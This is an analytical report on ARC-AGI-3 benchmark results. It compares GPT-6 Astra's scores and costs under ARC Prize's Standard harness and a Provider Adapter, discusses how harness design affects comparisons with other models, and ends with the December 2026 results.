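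The table gives Astra's scores on the 55 semi-private games and the cost of each run, rounded to the nearest $100.

| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Adapter score | Standard cost | Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
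| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

The adapter added 36 points at maximum effort and 80 at low effort. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that Astra scored 34 points more with the adapter and no reasoning effort than it did under Standard at maximum effort.

The adapter also saved time and money. Astra was about 3.7 times faster with the adapter and used 49% fewer tokens across the 167 combinations of game and effort level that it solved under both conditions. There were 480 possible combinations, counting public and semi-private games at six effort levels. The comparison excludes every game that Astra failed under Standard, so the savings on harder games could be different.

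Under Standard, Astra scored twice as high with no reasoning effort as with low effort. Each figure comes from a single run, but chance alone is unlikely to explain the 17.7-point gap. Assuming the same spread of 30 points per game, the difference between two runs of 55 games has a standard error of about 5.7 points. The gap may arise because the Standard harness discards private reasoning but keeps visible text. At low effort, Astra may have done a little reasoning in private and lost it, whereas with no reasoning effort it may have reasoned in the visible notes. Researchers could check this by comparing the notes from the two runs.

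The differences within the adapter column are too small to interpret. One completely failed game out of 55 lowers the score by 1.8 points, so a single game could explain why Astra scored 99.9% at high effort and 98.6% at maximum. The headline figures of 62.7% and 99.9% are the best of six runs in each column and come from different effort levels. At maximum effort, the two columns' scores are 62.7% and 98.6%.

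With the adapter, the tests cost more at each step down from maximum effort to none, probably because with less reasoning, a model needs more actions, and each action requires another request to the developer's servers.

All of these runs exceeded ARC Prize's $10,000 limit. Opus 4.8 had also exceeded it by June, when ARC Prize announced that it would introduce a hard maximum cost per game. Spread evenly over 55 games, $10,000 is $182 per game, while Astra's best Standard run cost an average of $475. Enforcing such a limit would probably have stopped Astra in some games and lowered its score. If ARC Prize enforced it for other models, those models had a smaller budget than Astra. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* named both harnesses by September, but still said it showed only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run.

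### Astra's 99.9% against Sol's 7.8%

The most widely repeated comparison set Astra's 99.9% against Sol's 7.8%. Both scores come from the semi-private games, but Astra ran with the Provider Adapter and Sol ran with July's official harness. Constantin criticised the comparison in The Next Web and admitted that the site's own launch coverage had used it.

ARC Prize's *Results* page makes it easy to repeat the same mistake. A version with results through November 20 lists GPT-6 at 99.95% and GPT-5.6 at 7.78% in one ARC-AGI-3 column, without identifying the harness used for either score. ARC Prize had promised in September to label the condition for each result.

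Comparing Astra's 62.7% with Sol's 7.8% requires knowing whether the Standard harness was the same in both tests. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* page didn't mention harnesses in July, but other descriptions suggest that the basic design stayed the same. OpenAI wrote in July that Sol could see its past moves and brief notes, and ARC Prize described Standard in September as carrying forward notes chosen by the model. The prompt had changed to invite such notes around the start of June, before Sol's result.

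The answer format seems to have changed. According to the June prompt, the harness would execute the last action a model mentioned. By August, ARC Prize's documentation required a structured answer, and the harness no longer looked for an action in ordinary text. This change could have come before or after Sol's test.

A change in the official harness is unlikely to explain a gain of 55 points. If the test had become that much easier, weaker models should have improved sharply too, but the results page lists 10.1% for Grok 4.7 in September and 2.8% for Claude Haiku 5.5 in October. The best check would be to run Sol again on the September version of the harness.

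If we assume the harness was effectively the same, we can separate the model's contribution from the adapter's. Nobody appears to have published a score for Sol on the semi-private games with OpenAI's memory settings, so the table uses the earlier estimates.

| Maximum effort, semi-private games | Standard | With retained reasoning and compaction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | about 22 to 33% (estimated) |
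| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Going from Sol under Standard to Astra with the adapter raises the score by 90.8 points. If we change the model first, the model adds 54.9 points and the adapter 35.9. If we change the memory settings first, they add about 15 to 25 points and the model adds 66 to 76. The order matters because the settings helped Astra by more points than they probably would have helped Sol. In either order, the new model accounts for at least 60% of the gain, so the title of Constantin's article overstates the case. Astra reached its best score only with the harness, but Sol had scored only 38.3% on the public games with the same two settings.

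### What a neutral interface measures

ARC Prize defends the Standard harness as an "apples-to-apples comparison" and believes a future general AI should be able to solve the games with it. Every model gets the same information and the same way to store notes. Readers can inspect those notes, so they have a better chance of finding out why a model failed. The test also doesn't depend on a summary that the developer's servers produce. If a developer changed its compaction method, a later run with the Provider Adapter might score differently even if ARC Prize's code had not changed.

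OpenAI objects that an identical interface can affect models differently. It trains its models to use their earlier reasoning and deploys them that way in its products. The Standard harness removes this reasoning and requires the model to write visible notes instead, which it may have had less practice doing. OpenAI has a commercial interest, since it advises evaluators to use its newer API, but its experiment supports the objection.

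The Standard score therefore partly measures how well a model writes notes to itself. ARC Prize found Astra's notes more precise and denser than those of other models, with compressed entries such as "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west". Good note-taking is a useful skill and may explain part of Astra's lead over Sol under Standard. But a model could be excellent at discovering the rules of a game and still do badly because it writes down too little.

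The adapter makes the comparison with people fairer. Human testers had no scratch pad, but they could remember their reasoning from one move to the next. A model that has to reconstruct its reasoning before every action has a handicap that the testers didn't have. With the adapter, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the median successful tester on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. These results are stronger evidence of how efficiently Astra can learn the games than its Standard score.

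The adapter is also more informative for people who want to use a model through its developer's API, since they can turn on the same features. The Standard harness is better for ranking models under identical conditions, provided readers understand that note-taking is part of the test. A large gap between the two scores shows that the model depends heavily on its developer's memory system.

### The results of December 4

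ARC Prize released its 2026 results on December 4, and the news site Paktechstan reported the figures two days later. Tufa Labs won the Kaggle competition with 72.56%.

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another strong entry, which scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard. It ran an open model on one graphics processor for up to nine hours. The agent tested its ideas with short series of actions and saved confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable programs in files that remained available after its context filled up. Frieder attributes the result to many design and training choices together. The score is higher than GPT-6 Astra's 62.7% under Standard, but this doesn't show that the open model is better, because the games, tools and budgets differ.

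The commercial models reportedly scored as follows. The figure listed as Claude Fable 5.2's adapter score comes from ARC Prize's unlabelled results list. It is probably an adapter score, because the list's figures for the other two models match their adapter scores.

| Model | Standard | Provider Adapter | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% | 16.5 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | 29.7 |
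| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% | 47.7 |

Fable leads under Standard, and GPT-6.2 Astra leads with the adapter. The adapter scores are no longer much help in identifying the best model, since all three are close to the maximum and the 2.3 points between Astra and Fable amount to little more than one failed game. The Standard scores still separate the models, especially Gemini from the other two. Fable's 10.9-point lead over Astra is less certain. If we assume the same spread of 30 points per game, the lead is just under two standard errors, so it would be worth running each model a second time before treating that order as settled.
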